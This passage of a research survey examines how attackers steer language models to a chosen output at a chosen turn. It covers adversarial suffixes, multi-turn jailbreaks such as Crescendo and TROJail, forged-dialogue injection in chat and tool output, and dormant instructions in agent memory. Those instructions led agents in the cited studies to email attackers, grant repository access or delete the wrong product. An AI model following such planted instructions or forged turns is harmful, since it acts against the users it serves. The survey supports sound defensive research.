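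With the optimised suffix, the three models gave the planted answer for 100%, 98% and 98% of the documents written to support the false claim. For real web texts in which the dataset's creators had replaced one name, the rates were 88%, 93% and 95%. Random suffixes produced the planted answer for only 29%, 6% and 6% of the first set. The best of ten plain-language instructions achieved 96%, 69% and 99%, so the optimised suffix made a large difference only on Mistral. The researchers chose the best instruction after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates its rates.

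A judge model read every answer in full and failed any that took back the planted claim. A simple search for the planted name would have counted between 71% and 98% of the answers as successes even without any suffix, because the models often repeated the false claim to deny it.

The retractions also show why the end-of-turn token is useful. When the researchers replaced the ending of the target with "because", which invites an explanation, success on the same 60 questions fell from 100% to 75%. The median answer grew from one word to 88, and the failed responses stated the planted fact and then argued against it. The attack needed the end-of-turn token on Gemma, but on Llama and Mistral a full stop was enough and the token made no measurable difference.

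Even a very low loss did not guarantee that the response would begin with the target. In one case on Llama, the target was "Zora Neale Hurston" as the main character of a novel and the loss was 0.008, yet the response began by naming the true character. Dinh Ho and colleagues explain that the target constrains only the first tokens of a response, which accounts for later retractions but not for a response that didn't begin with the target. Under greedy decoding, a loss that low should have produced the target, so the model may have received a slightly different input in the test than during the search.

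The suffix did not contain the answer. When the researchers replaced the BBC and other planted answers in the documents with new ones and left the suffixes unchanged, the models gave the new answer 90%, 74% and 59% of the time. The suffix makes the model rely on the document for its answer, so an attacker who writes the document can often choose that answer. However, this shows control only over a short factual answer, which is much less than control over the wording of a paragraph.

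One suffix can also work on many documents. Suffixes optimised on 20 documents for each model worked on 97%, 86% and 91% of other documents. Dinh Ho and colleagues did not test whether a suffix found on one model works on another, which an attacker without white-box access would need. They note that Zou and colleagues had shown such transfer for jailbreaks. But a jailbreak leaves the model free to choose its words, so that result is weak evidence that control over an exact answer would also transfer.

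### How many tokens can an attacker dictate?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, studied much longer targets by giving the attacker the added power to change activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes from its input tokens. Fort altered the activations of the first $a$ tokens, just after the model had converted them into vectors, using gradients to find a change that would make the model continue with a specified sequence. The contexts and targets were random tokens, and an attack succeeded only if greedy decoding produced every target token.

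The longest target that an attack could produce half the time, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ was about 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 128 for one with 1.4 billion and 105 for one with 2.8 billion. In the two larger models, an attacker who changed the activations of a single token could therefore dictate the exact wording of about 100 tokens of output, or several sentences.

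Replacing the tokens themselves was far weaker. On the 70-million-parameter model, an attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one output token. For a single random target token, an attack needed about 12 replacements to succeed half the time. This is similar to the result of Bhargava and colleagues, who succeeded 46% of the time with up to ten control tokens on a model a hundred times larger.

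Fort explains the gap by the number of bits the attacker controls. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries $\log_2 V \approx 15.6$ bits. In the smallest Pythia model, its activation vector has $d = 512$ numbers with $p = 16$ bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. The number of input bits needed per output bit is then

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V} = \frac{8192}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7.$$

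For token replacement, the figure is about 8.3. Attacking activations lets an attacker dictate roughly 200 times as much text per position, but the attacker also controls about 500 times as many bits there. Per bit controlled, token replacement is more efficient, but only by a factor of 2.6. Fort sees this similarity as support for the view that models are vulnerable because attackers control more dimensions of the input than they need to determine the output.

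The match is striking, but it comes from one very small model. The figure of 21.7 is also too high if the model does not use all 16 bits of each activation, and a better search than Fort's token-by-token one would lower the 8.3.

Users of a text-only service cannot set activations, but users of a service that accepts images may be able to influence them, because some models convert an image into activation vectors and insert them among those of the text. Fort cites image models that take 150,528 numbers as input. In the smallest Pythia model, about 21 activation values dictate one token. If an attacker could use each image input as effectively as one of those values, a single image could dictate about 7,000 tokens. This estimate is far too optimistic for a real attack, because the image first passes through an encoder that the attacker does not control, and the picture should still look normal.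 Fort put no limit on the size of the activation changes and tested no images. Still, the estimate suggests that an image has more than enough capacity for a target string of a dozen tokens.

### What carries over to a later turn?

If the attacker is the user and writes the message at the chosen turn after reading everything the model has said, the history is another imposed text, and the results for single responses apply fairly directly. With white-box access, the attacker could run a new search between turns. The main reservation is that those results come from much shorter texts than a real conversation, which can run to thousands of tokens. Bhargava and colleagues used passages of at most 32 tokens, and Fort's token replacements used contexts of 40.

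An attacker whose text enters earlier has a harder problem. Reachability means that for every history $H$, there is some input $u$ that produces the target $y^*$. The early attacker has to commit to one input that works for most of the histories that might follow:

$$\Pr_H\left[\text{the model produces } y^* \text{ from } u \text{ and } H\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate the attacker will accept. The first condition does not imply the second, just as a key for every door does not make a master key.

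Fort's results show that distance alone does little to stop the attack. With up to 100 random tokens between the altered activations and the target, the attack lost no measurable strength. With 2,000 tokens in between, the activations of one token still dictated about eight tokens. But Fort optimised each attack with the intervening tokens already in place, so the attacker knew exactly what they would be.

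Fort also looked for single changes that worked in up to eight contexts at once, each with its own target. The length of text the attack could dictate fell in proportion to the number of contexts. A delayed attack is easier in one respect, because it needs the same target string in every conversation. But the model could give far more than eight different sets of answers about sourdough, and Fort did not test the changes on contexts left out of the optimisation.

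Dinh Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test. The document and suffix appeared only in the first message, and the user then repeated the question at turns two and three. The table shows how often the model still gave the planted answer, counting only questions for which both the suffix and the best written instruction had worked at turn one.

| Model | Suffix, turn two | Suffix, turn three | Instruction, turn two | Instruction, turn three |
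|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17% | 16% | 81% | 97% |
| Mistral | 88% | 87% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemma | 32% | 31% | 52% | 68% |

Near-perfect control at turn one is therefore weak evidence of control at turn two. Llama often corrected itself without prompting. The plain instruction lasted better on both models where the suffix failed, perhaps because an instruction still makes sense when the model reads it again, while the suffix fits only the exact input the search optimised it for.

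The researchers then took questions on which the planted answer had survived turn one but not turn two, and optimised new suffixes for both turns together. On Llama, the answer survived turn two in 96% of 48 cases, compared with 15% when they put the same extra effort into turn one alone. The corresponding rates were 96% and 40% on Gemma (25 cases), and 76% and 53% on Mistral (38 cases). With joint optimisation, the answer also survived turn three, which was not part of the objective, in 94% of cases on Llama, 92% on Gemma and 74% on Mistral.

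An attacker can thus prepare for a later turn, at least under favourable conditions. In this test, the attacker knew the user's second message word for word, and the response in between was usually the short answer the attacker had already dictated. The test did not include a long response of the model's own choosing. It also required the planted answer at turn one instead of normal behaviour. For an attacker who wants the answer only at turn two, that would count as leakage.

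The attack also worked less well when the researchers replaced the original question with one about a fact that follows from the planted one, such as the country where the developer of macOS is based. A suffix optimised for the original question alone produced the answer that fits the false claim in 16% of cases on Llama, 41% on Mistral and 77% on Gemma. Including five or six such questions in the search raised the rates on unseen questions to 68%, 67% and 88%. An attacker who cannot write the user's later messages would therefore benefit from optimising for many questions the user might ask.

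## How precisely can ordinary messages steer a conversation towards a chosen turn?

Most users of a commercial chatbot can't run a gradient-based search for a suffix, but they write every user message and can read each response before writing the next. Multi-turn jailbreaks exploit this with messages in ordinary language. A second language model, the attacker model, usually writes them. These jailbreaks aim to elicit harmful content, so they show how far such messages can control the subject of a response, whether the model refuses, and the turn at which it complies.

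### The loop behind multi-turn jailbreaks

An attack starts with a strategy, such as a persona or a series of topics that leads from background information to the forbidden request. The attacker model uses the strategy to write a message, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response against the attacker's objective. A controller, which can be a simple set of rules, then decides whether to continue to the next turn, rewrite the last message, return to an earlier turn or stop. Zhang and colleagues treat strategy, message writing, judging, rewriting and flow control as five interchangeable parts. Some attacks use messages that are all planned in advance, while in others the attacker model writes each message after reading the last response.

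Li and colleagues describe a general form of the multi-turn attack in which the loop stops at the first success. The attacker sets the maximum number of turns, but the target model's responses determine the turn on which the attack succeeds.

The best-known strategy is gradual escalation. The attacker first asks about the general subject in ways that give the model no reason to refuse, then uses the model's answers to ask for a little more, and makes the real objective explicit only near the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why this works. Many safety mechanisms are most reliable when a single message contains the whole harmful request, and by the time the request becomes specific, the model may have accepted part of the framing and produced text that makes a refusal less likely.

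### From Crescendo to human red teams

Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, is the standard example of gradual escalation. It uses one fixed strategy but adapts each message to the conversation so far and changes course when the model refuses.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, made the decision to advance or retreat more explicit. Their attacker model first drafts a whole series of messages. After each response, the program measures how similar in meaning the response is to the attacker's objective. Call this similarity $S(t)$ at turn $t$, and let $S'(t)$ be the similarity when the model receives the same message without any history. The program compares three values:

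- If $S(t)$ is higher than both $S(t-1)$ and $S'(t)$, the response came closer to the objective and the history helped, so the attack moves on.
- If $S(t)$ is lower than $S(t-1)$ but $S'(t)$ is higher than $S(t-1)$, the message would have done better without the history, so the attack goes back a turn.
- Otherwise, the attacker model rewrites the current message.

Chain of Attack stops when a judge model decides that the attack has succeeded, or when the attempts run out. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-3.5-turbo, it succeeded 28% of the time without adapting to the model's responses and 68% when it adapted. PAIR, an earlier attack that uses feedback to rewrite a single message, succeeded 60% of the time. Adapting to the responses therefore mattered more on GPT-3.5-turbo than having several turns. On Llama 2, Chain of Attack succeeded 4% of the time without adapting and 28% when it adapted,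 while PAIR succeeded 10% of the time. All of these models date from 2023.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) replaced the attacker model with experienced human red teamers, who used a chat interface and had 30 minutes for each harmful request. Up to three people tried each request independently, other people reviewed the claimed successes, and GPT-4o made a final check. The researchers tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, with 240 requests and compared the results with six automated single-turn attacks.

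| Defence | Humans, several turns | Any of six automated attacks | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline contrast, success rates above 70% for humans and in single digits for automated attacks, holds for LAT and Cygnet in this table. It doesn't hold for RR, where humans reached only 51.7%, or for DeRTa, where the best automated attack reached 35%. The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. The human attacks also used several turns while the automated ones used one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from the extra turns.

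The researchers released a dataset of 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. The red teamers had a time limit, and successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. They aimed to get a harmful response at any turn within the time allowed.

### Which part of the attack does the work?

Zhang and colleagues first compared the five attacks in MT-JailBench to see which ideas make an attack effective. Each attack had the same ten-interaction budget, and a success counted only if all three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of 159 requests, X-Teaming on 59.8% and Chain of Attack on 44.7%, while ActorBreaker and Foot-In-The-Door each succeeded on fewer than 20%. On GPT-5, X-Teaming had the highest success rate at 25.2%, compared with 18.3% for Crescendo.

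They then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks. Changing how the attack writes its messages lowered the success rate most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message after reading the previous response, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The drop in success rate is consistent with the effect of feedback in Chain of Attack, although the message writers also differ in other ways.

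Having many strategies mattered less than one might expect. X-Teaming prepares a different strategy for each run, while Crescendo always uses the same one, though random sampling makes every conversation different. When Zhang and colleagues gave both attacks the same rewriting and flow control, Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming caught up only after trying more strategies.

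When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control, the hybrid beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. It beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several, including Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast. Crescendo and the hybrid share the same message writing, so the decision to retry, go back or move on makes a large difference on some models, although Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of rewriting and flow control as moderate.

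In their survey of multi-turn methods, Li and colleagues also conclude from ablations that success depends more on how the attacker organises intent across turns than on context length or the number of queries.

### Which turns deserve the credit?

Researchers can also train the attacker model to conduct the conversation. They let it attack a target model many times and use reinforcement learning to make the more successful messages more likely. If a five-turn conversation ends in a harmful response, the training algorithm has to estimate how much each message contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

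Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, reward the conversation as a whole. For each harmful request, the attacker model conducts a group of conversations. The final response of conversation $i$ receives a harmfulness score $r_i$, and every message in the conversation gets the same credit,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Earlier methods had rewarded each message for the harmfulness of the immediate response, which penalises a harmless opening even if it makes the final request succeed.

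TROJail adds two signals for individual turns. The first is the harmfulness of the immediate response, or zero if the model refuses. The second is the similarity between the response and the original request, with more weight on later turns. Xiong and colleagues chose the first signal after inserting extra messages into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages raised the average score of the final response, but the most harmful ones provoked refusals and lowered it well below its original level.

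They also observed that similarity to the request rises steadily in successful conversations, while the harmfulness score jumps only at the last turn. The stopping rule largely guarantees that jump, because a conversation ends as soon as a response passes the harmfulness threshold.

TROJail succeeded on an average of 86.23% of requests across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three attempts, each up to five turns long, produced a harmful response. The same training with only the final score as reward succeeded on 81.43% of requests, and X-Teaming, which doesn't use such training, succeeded on 73.06%. So rewarding the outcome of the whole conversation accounts for more of TROJail's lead over X-Teaming than the two extra signals do. The comparison with older attacks depends heavily on the set-up. Xiong and colleagues measured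 a 2.5% success rate for Chain of Attack on Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhang and colleagues measured 83.7% for the same attack on Llama 3 8B, using its own judge and allowing up to 50 interactions.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, tried to measure each turn's contribution by deleting one earlier message and its response from a finished conversation, then having the model answer the final message again. They counted the deleted turn as critical if a harmful final response became safe, and as redundant if it stayed harmful. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and 52.9% were redundant. In failed attacks, deleting a turn made the final response harmful in 5.9% of cases.

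The paper's summary says that "only a few turns" drive success, but 47.1% is nearly half. The figure is also uncertain because the model's responses vary. Suppose the final message gets a harmful response 70% of the time, regardless of the earlier turns. Deleting any earlier turn would then appear to prevent 30% of the successes, although no earlier turn had any effect. Resampling the final response with the full history in place would measure this variation. The test can also miss turns that matter, because if two early messages have the same effect, deleting either one alone changes nothing.

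Crediting messages individually improved training, even though the measure of credit was noisy. He et al. based each message's credit on how much deleting it reduced the harmfulness of the final response. In failed conversations, they penalised messages that were unusually harmful or harmless for their position, or that strayed from the subject. The average success rate for a single attempt rose from 72.37% with equal credit for every message to 81.58%, and to 84.96% with a further penalty for messages that provoked refusals. The same credits can also be used to train defences.

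He and colleagues also found that successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker with only one conversation and a fixed target turn would therefore have to be more careful with some models than with others.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, give a message credit only for what happens from its own turn onwards. For turn $t$ of conversation $i$, they add up the scores of the current response and all later ones,

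$$R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + r_{i,t+1} + \dots + r_{i,T},$$

and, in the more successful of two versions, compare this sum with the sums at the same turn in the other conversations of the group. A late message then gets no credit for harm that the attack had already achieved. Park and colleagues report average success of 98.26% on the four models that Xiong and colleagues used, again counting any of five turns in up to three attempts.

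This objective rewards harm at every turn, so the attacker has reason to elicit harmful responses early and keep eliciting them. In successful attacks, the first harmful response came at turn 1.67 on average across five target models, so at least two-thirds of the successes must have come by turn two. Nearly all of these attacks would fail for someone who wants four normal responses and then a prescribed fifth, because harmful content would leak into the earlier turns.

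### How many of the messages does an attack need?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how much of a successful conversation is still necessary once the attacker has found the right messages. They took the last $k$ messages of an attack, sent them unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target model write new responses. If the original attack reached score $v_j$ at turn $j$ and the shortened one reaches $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$, the effective horizon is

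$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\, k \in \{1, \dots, j\} : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of score they allow. A horizon of two means that the last two messages are enough.

They applied this to successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B and by TROJail on Llama 3.1 8B. In two-turn attacks, the horizon averaged 73% of the conversation for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. The horizon of a two-turn attack is either one message or two, so the final message alone must have been enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. For longer attacks, the average was mostly between 50% and 60%. In a larger test with 1,500 requests, 111 X-Teaming attacks succeeded at turn five, and their horizon averaged 51.2%, or about two and a half messages.

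That resembles the share of critical turns that He and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. He and colleagues removed one turn from anywhere before the end and kept the other responses, whereas Wei and colleagues removed everything before a certain point and regenerated all the responses. Wei and colleagues' figure also depends on chance, since a short sequence that works 40% of the time will pass the test only sometimes. They note that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. The deleted messages may also have been essential for discovering the later ones.

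Training results suggest that they were. When Wei and colleagues reduced the credit that TROJail gives to messages before the effective horizon, success within three attempts rose by 6.9 points on average. Removing that credit helped in five of nine tests and hurt in the other four.

Unneeded history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five turns and allowed them up to five more. The attacker could continue from the full conversation, from the conversation up to its best-scoring turn, or from that shorter conversation cut to only the messages needed to reach the same score. The table shows the final success rates for X-Teaming on 159 harmful requests.

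| Target model | After five turns | Full history | Best turn, all earlier history | Best turn, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.1% | 33.9% |

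The short history did best on every model, although finding it takes extra replays, so the methods did not use the same amount of compute. Success also depended heavily on the target model. Five turns of X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B, but on 14% to 47% of requests to the last four models in the table, which date from 2026. The attacker model was the older Qwen2.5-32B, and a stronger one might do better.

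The short horizon mostly helps an attacker who wants control at a chosen turn. If an attack that succeeded at turn five needs only its last two or three messages, it could also work at other turns. The attacker could chat about something unrelated and start the attack two turns before the chosen one. Wei and colleagues did not test this, because they only removed history and never added harmless turns. The TROJail study came closer, because each inserted message moved the rest of the attack one turn later. Some insertions even helped, but they were related to the harmful request, and a long unrelated conversation might have a different effect.

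### Can the attacker fix the turn in advance?

A few methods settle the turn at which the harmful response should come before the conversation begins. In the ICON attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker model writes a series of set-up messages and one final attack message, and only the response to the final message counts. If the model refuses or gives an empty answer, ICON keeps the set-up and rewrites the final message. It switches to a different context, for example from a research setting to a fictional one, only after several failures. Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.1% on eight models, including these retries.

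They chose the contexts using a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which they placed each of 50 harmful requests in five contexts. The best context depended on the type of request. They rescaled the scores so that the best context for each type got 100 and the worst got 0. A zero means only that the other four contexts did better, which doesn't support their claim that some combinations "fail completely".

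Users can also retry a turn by hand if the interface lets them edit and resend a message, which removes the failed exchange from the history. They can then stay at turn four, for example, and try different wordings until one works. Without this feature, each refusal stays in the history and uses up a turn.

Park and colleagues describe two more attacks that focus on the end of the conversation. AMA keeps the context benign and changes the meaning of the task only in the final turn. SEMA plans all the messages at once, and its training rewards only the last response. They also tested SEMA and their own attacker with a single attempt, counting only success on the last of five turns, which comes closest to measuring control over timing. On the four models behind their headline result, their own attacker averages about 75% by this measure, compared with 98.26% when success on any turn in three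 attempts counts. SEMA averages about 62%, compared with 86.58%. On gpt-oss-20b, which neither attacker had trained against, neither exceeded 4% on any benchmark.

Neither those last-turn rates nor ICON's success condition checks for leakage at earlier turns, although ICON's set-up messages are meant to look harmless.

All these studies measure success by harmful content, and none requires an exact string. An attacker could run the same loop with a program that checks for the target string instead of a judge, but the results would provide little guidance. A judge can give partial credit to a response that gets closer to the forbidden recipe, while an exact-match test gives zero to nearly every response, however close. A similarity score like the one in Chain of Attack would provide some guidance towards the right meaning, but not the exact wording.

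A user doesn't need a multi-turn attack to make the model say a harmless sentence. They can ask it at turn four to repeat "You should buy Tallow Hill flour", and it will probably do so, but they gain nothing because they already had the sentence. Controlling the exact wording is more useful to an attacker when somebody else will read the response and believe it, and in that case the attacker usually isn't the one writing the messages.

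## Can planted text pose as earlier turns or wait for a later one?

A third party who hides text in a document, web page or tool output can't follow up on it, but the text can still imitate earlier turns, so that the model answers as if a conversation had already taken place. It can also contain an instruction or a false fact that has no effect until a later request.

### Why does a forged exchange work?

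Chen and Yao (2024), in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, point out that a model cannot check whether a passage came from the role that the chat template's tags assign to it. If the input contains what looks like one of the model's earlier responses, the model can't look up whether it gave that response. He et al. relied on this limitation when they deleted turns from finished conversations.

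Programs that use a model through a developer interface often send the full history with every request, so whoever controls the program can rewrite that history. Other attackers have to fit forged turns into a single message or document. Suppose a user asks a model to translate a bread recipe from a web page. The page ends with a fake finished translation and a fake user message that asks the model to write "You should buy Tallow Hill flour", so the translation appears to be done and the attacker's request appears to be the user's latest.

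Chen and Yao tested three versions of this attack. The first contains an invented response that fits the user's request, and the second contains a stock refusal that fits any request. Both imitate the template's tags. The third also uses a stock response, but marks the speakers with ordinary words. They used harmless target sentences and tested the public web interfaces of ChatGPT and Qwen, with 200 tasks per platform and five runs per task. An attack succeeded if the model gave the exact target, the target with a supporting explanation, or a close paraphrase. They compared these attacks with a plain instruction to ignore the original request.

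| Attack | GPT-4o, any success | GPT-4o, exact text | Qwen2.5, any success | Qwen2.5, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 78.7% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 61.6% |
| Forged exchange, fitting response | 92.0% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 77.4% |
| Forged exchange, stock refusal | 89.3% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 67.8% |
| Forged exchange, no template tags | 85.3% | 69.4% | 76.5% | 67.3% |

The forged exchange helped, but the plain instruction already worked more than two-thirds of the time. Comparing the last two rows, the tags added only 4.0 points to overall success on GPT-4o and 1.7 on Qwen2.5, possibly because the software broke the typed tags into ordinary tokens, as Edelman and colleagues describe, and the model saw only an imitation of the real tags. For exact wording on GPT-4o, the version without tags was barely better than the plain instruction.

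Some attacks failed because the model produced the target sentence and then corrected it. In one case it said, as instructed, that numbers have no absolute answers, but added that 5 + 7 is 12. The stock refusal also sometimes failed because the model reconsidered the original question and answered it.

An exact match in about four out of five attempts is a lot of control over wording for an attack in ordinary language, though these models date from 2024. The forged turns only make the current response look like a later one, so the attack does not control an actual later turn. The response comes whenever the user submits the text.

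### Forged dialogues in tool output

Developers train agents, which are models that can use tools, to give the most authority to the developer's instructions, less to the user's messages, and the least to tool output. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted text in tool output and formatted it with imitations of the tags that mark the more trusted roles. They also adapted the gradual persuasion of multi-turn jailbreaks to this setting. Since the attacker can't talk to the agent, they had GPT-4.1 write a complete seven-turn dialogue for each malicious instruction, in which the supposed user explains why the action is necessary and the supposed assistant agrees to carry it out.

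The table averages the results over six open models on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the whole injected task.

| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction in forged tags | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Plain dialogue | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Dialogue in forged tags | 52.3% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, the dialogue without tags did worse than the plain instruction, so the persuasion helped there only when it looked like a real conversation. On AgentDojo, it helped even without tags. These results are averages, and models differed widely. Kimi-K2, for example, was less vulnerable to the tagged dialogue than to the tagged instruction on both benchmarks.

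An attacker doesn't need to know the exact template. Chang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are not public, with tags copied from Qwen-3. Compared with the plain instruction, the tags raised average success from 4.4% to 29.6% on InjecAgent and from 7.6% to 23.5% on AgentDojo.

These attacks target an action by the agent, such as a payment, and don't specify the wording of its response. They take effect while the agent is still working on the request that brought in the planted text. The seven forged turns all arrive at once, so the result shows how much a false conversation history can influence the current turn, not a later one.

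### Instructions that wait

Dinh Ho and colleagues showed that a planted answer can survive into later turns, but in their test the attack had already taken effect at turn one. A dormant instruction should leave the first response alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, define such an attack by two conditions. Let $h_t$ be the record of everything the agent does for the user's request at interaction $t$, which corresponds roughly to a turn, and let $U(h_t)$ equal 1 if the attacker's objective is achieved there. If the agent reads the planted text at interaction $t$ and the attack takes effect $k$ interactions later, then

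$$U(h_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad U(h_{t+k}) = 1.$$

This resembles the rule for a target string at a chosen turn, with an action in place of the string. It is looser because it rules out early success only at the interaction where the text is planted, not at those in between.

The planted text can persist in the conversation history, the agent's memory, or its skills, which are saved instructions for certain kinds of task. Text that is only in the history is gone when the user starts a new conversation. Memory and skills can carry it beyond the conversation, but the agent first has to save it there and later retrieve it.

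The researchers built 1,896 test cases with simulated tools. In some, the planted text was an instruction to do something harmful when a certain kind of request came up. In others, the instruction lacked a detail that the agent first had to get from the user. One agent, when asked about coffee shops, requested the names of a private code repository and a collaborator. It then gave the collaborator access and listed the coffee shops. In the remaining cases, the planted text was a false fact. The table shows average attack success over seven models. The harmful action was usually due at the second interaction. The first column of figures covers comparable attacks that take effect during the first request.

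| Planted text | First request | History | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with a missing detail | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

An agent that ignores planted text at first may therefore still act on it later. Where the text is planted also matters, and the effect differs by model. GPT-5.4 never acted on a dormant instruction in the conversation history, but did so in 35.2% of cases when the instruction was in memory. DeepSeek-R1 acted on dormant instructions more often when they were in the history (74.1%) than when they were in memory (21.6%).

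False facts succeeded most often, probably because the user requests the action and the attacker only changes a detail. In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to delete a discontinued product from a shop, and it deleted the product whose number the attacker had supplied. The agent had no suspicious instruction to refuse, since the user had asked it to delete a product.

Delaying the trigger weakened the attack mainly when the false fact was in the conversation history. As the researchers added unrelated requests and moved the trigger from the second interaction to as late as the twentieth, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false fact was in the history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in skills.

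Agents can save planted text much more often than they act on it. With dormant instructions and memory, agents called the memory-update function in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 32.4%. For false facts in skills, the figures were 65.6% and 58.8%. An instruction that fails once may also work the next time. For Qwen3.5-Plus, dormant instructions that the agent had written to memory worked in 41.0% of cases at the first suitable request, and a second such request in a new session raised the total to 85.6%. This helps an attacker who can wait, but the attacker can't be sure which request will set off the attack.

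It is unclear how well results from simulated tools carry over to real agents, so the researchers ran 150 more cases on each of two models in OpenCode, a working agent framework, with real file, database and web operations in isolated test environments. About 40% of the attacks succeeded on each model. In these tests, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action happened during the later request.

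### When a stored instruction does nothing

Even if the agent retrieves the planted text from memory, the later request may give it no chance to act on that text. Leong (2026) tested this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with an agent that answers emails and keeps a memory. In the first of four sessions, the agent reads a forged compliance memo telling it to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. Two harmless sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The software deletes the conversation history between sessions but keeps the memory and the document store.

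Of 29 commercial model versions, seven sent an email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was usually in their memory. But these three hardly ever sent any email, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. Leong then gave them the content and asked them to send the email, with GPT-5.1 as a control.

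| Model | Address in memory | Email to attacker, draft request | Email to attacker, send request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The figures for memory come from the runs with the draft request. Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and changed both the content and the permission to send, so we can't tell which made the difference. But the follow-up does show that the zeros didn't prove resistance.

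The content of the agent's memory also seems to matter. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent sent the email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where its memory held a plain instruction to forward emails. It never did so in the other 23 runs, where the memory contained a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the attacker's address. Counting memory writes would not capture this difference, since GPT-5.6-luna saved something in all ten of its runs but never the attacker's address.

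The storage rates probably overstate the danger for ordinary users, because the user in the first session explicitly asks the agent to find compliance rules and save them, and two of the three documents in the store come from the attacker. The test also provides little evidence about precise timing, because an email to the attacker counts as a success in any of the four sessions. In one set of 40 runs, Qwen-3-32B sent the email in the third session every time and again in the fourth. This counts as complete success by Leong's measure, but it would be leakage for an attacker who wanted the email only in the fourth session.

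### A false memory that waits for a topic

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the flour example. The attacker uses a document to make an assistant remember something false about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. The attacker sees neither the assistant's memory nor the later conversation. As with an altered image that takes effect when the user asks about shares, the trigger is a topic, but here the topic can come up in a new conversation.

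The attack has to get through three stages. The assistant must write the false memory, the software must retrieve it later, and the response must reflect it. If we take each rate only over the cases that passed the previous stage,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \cdot P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \cdot P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

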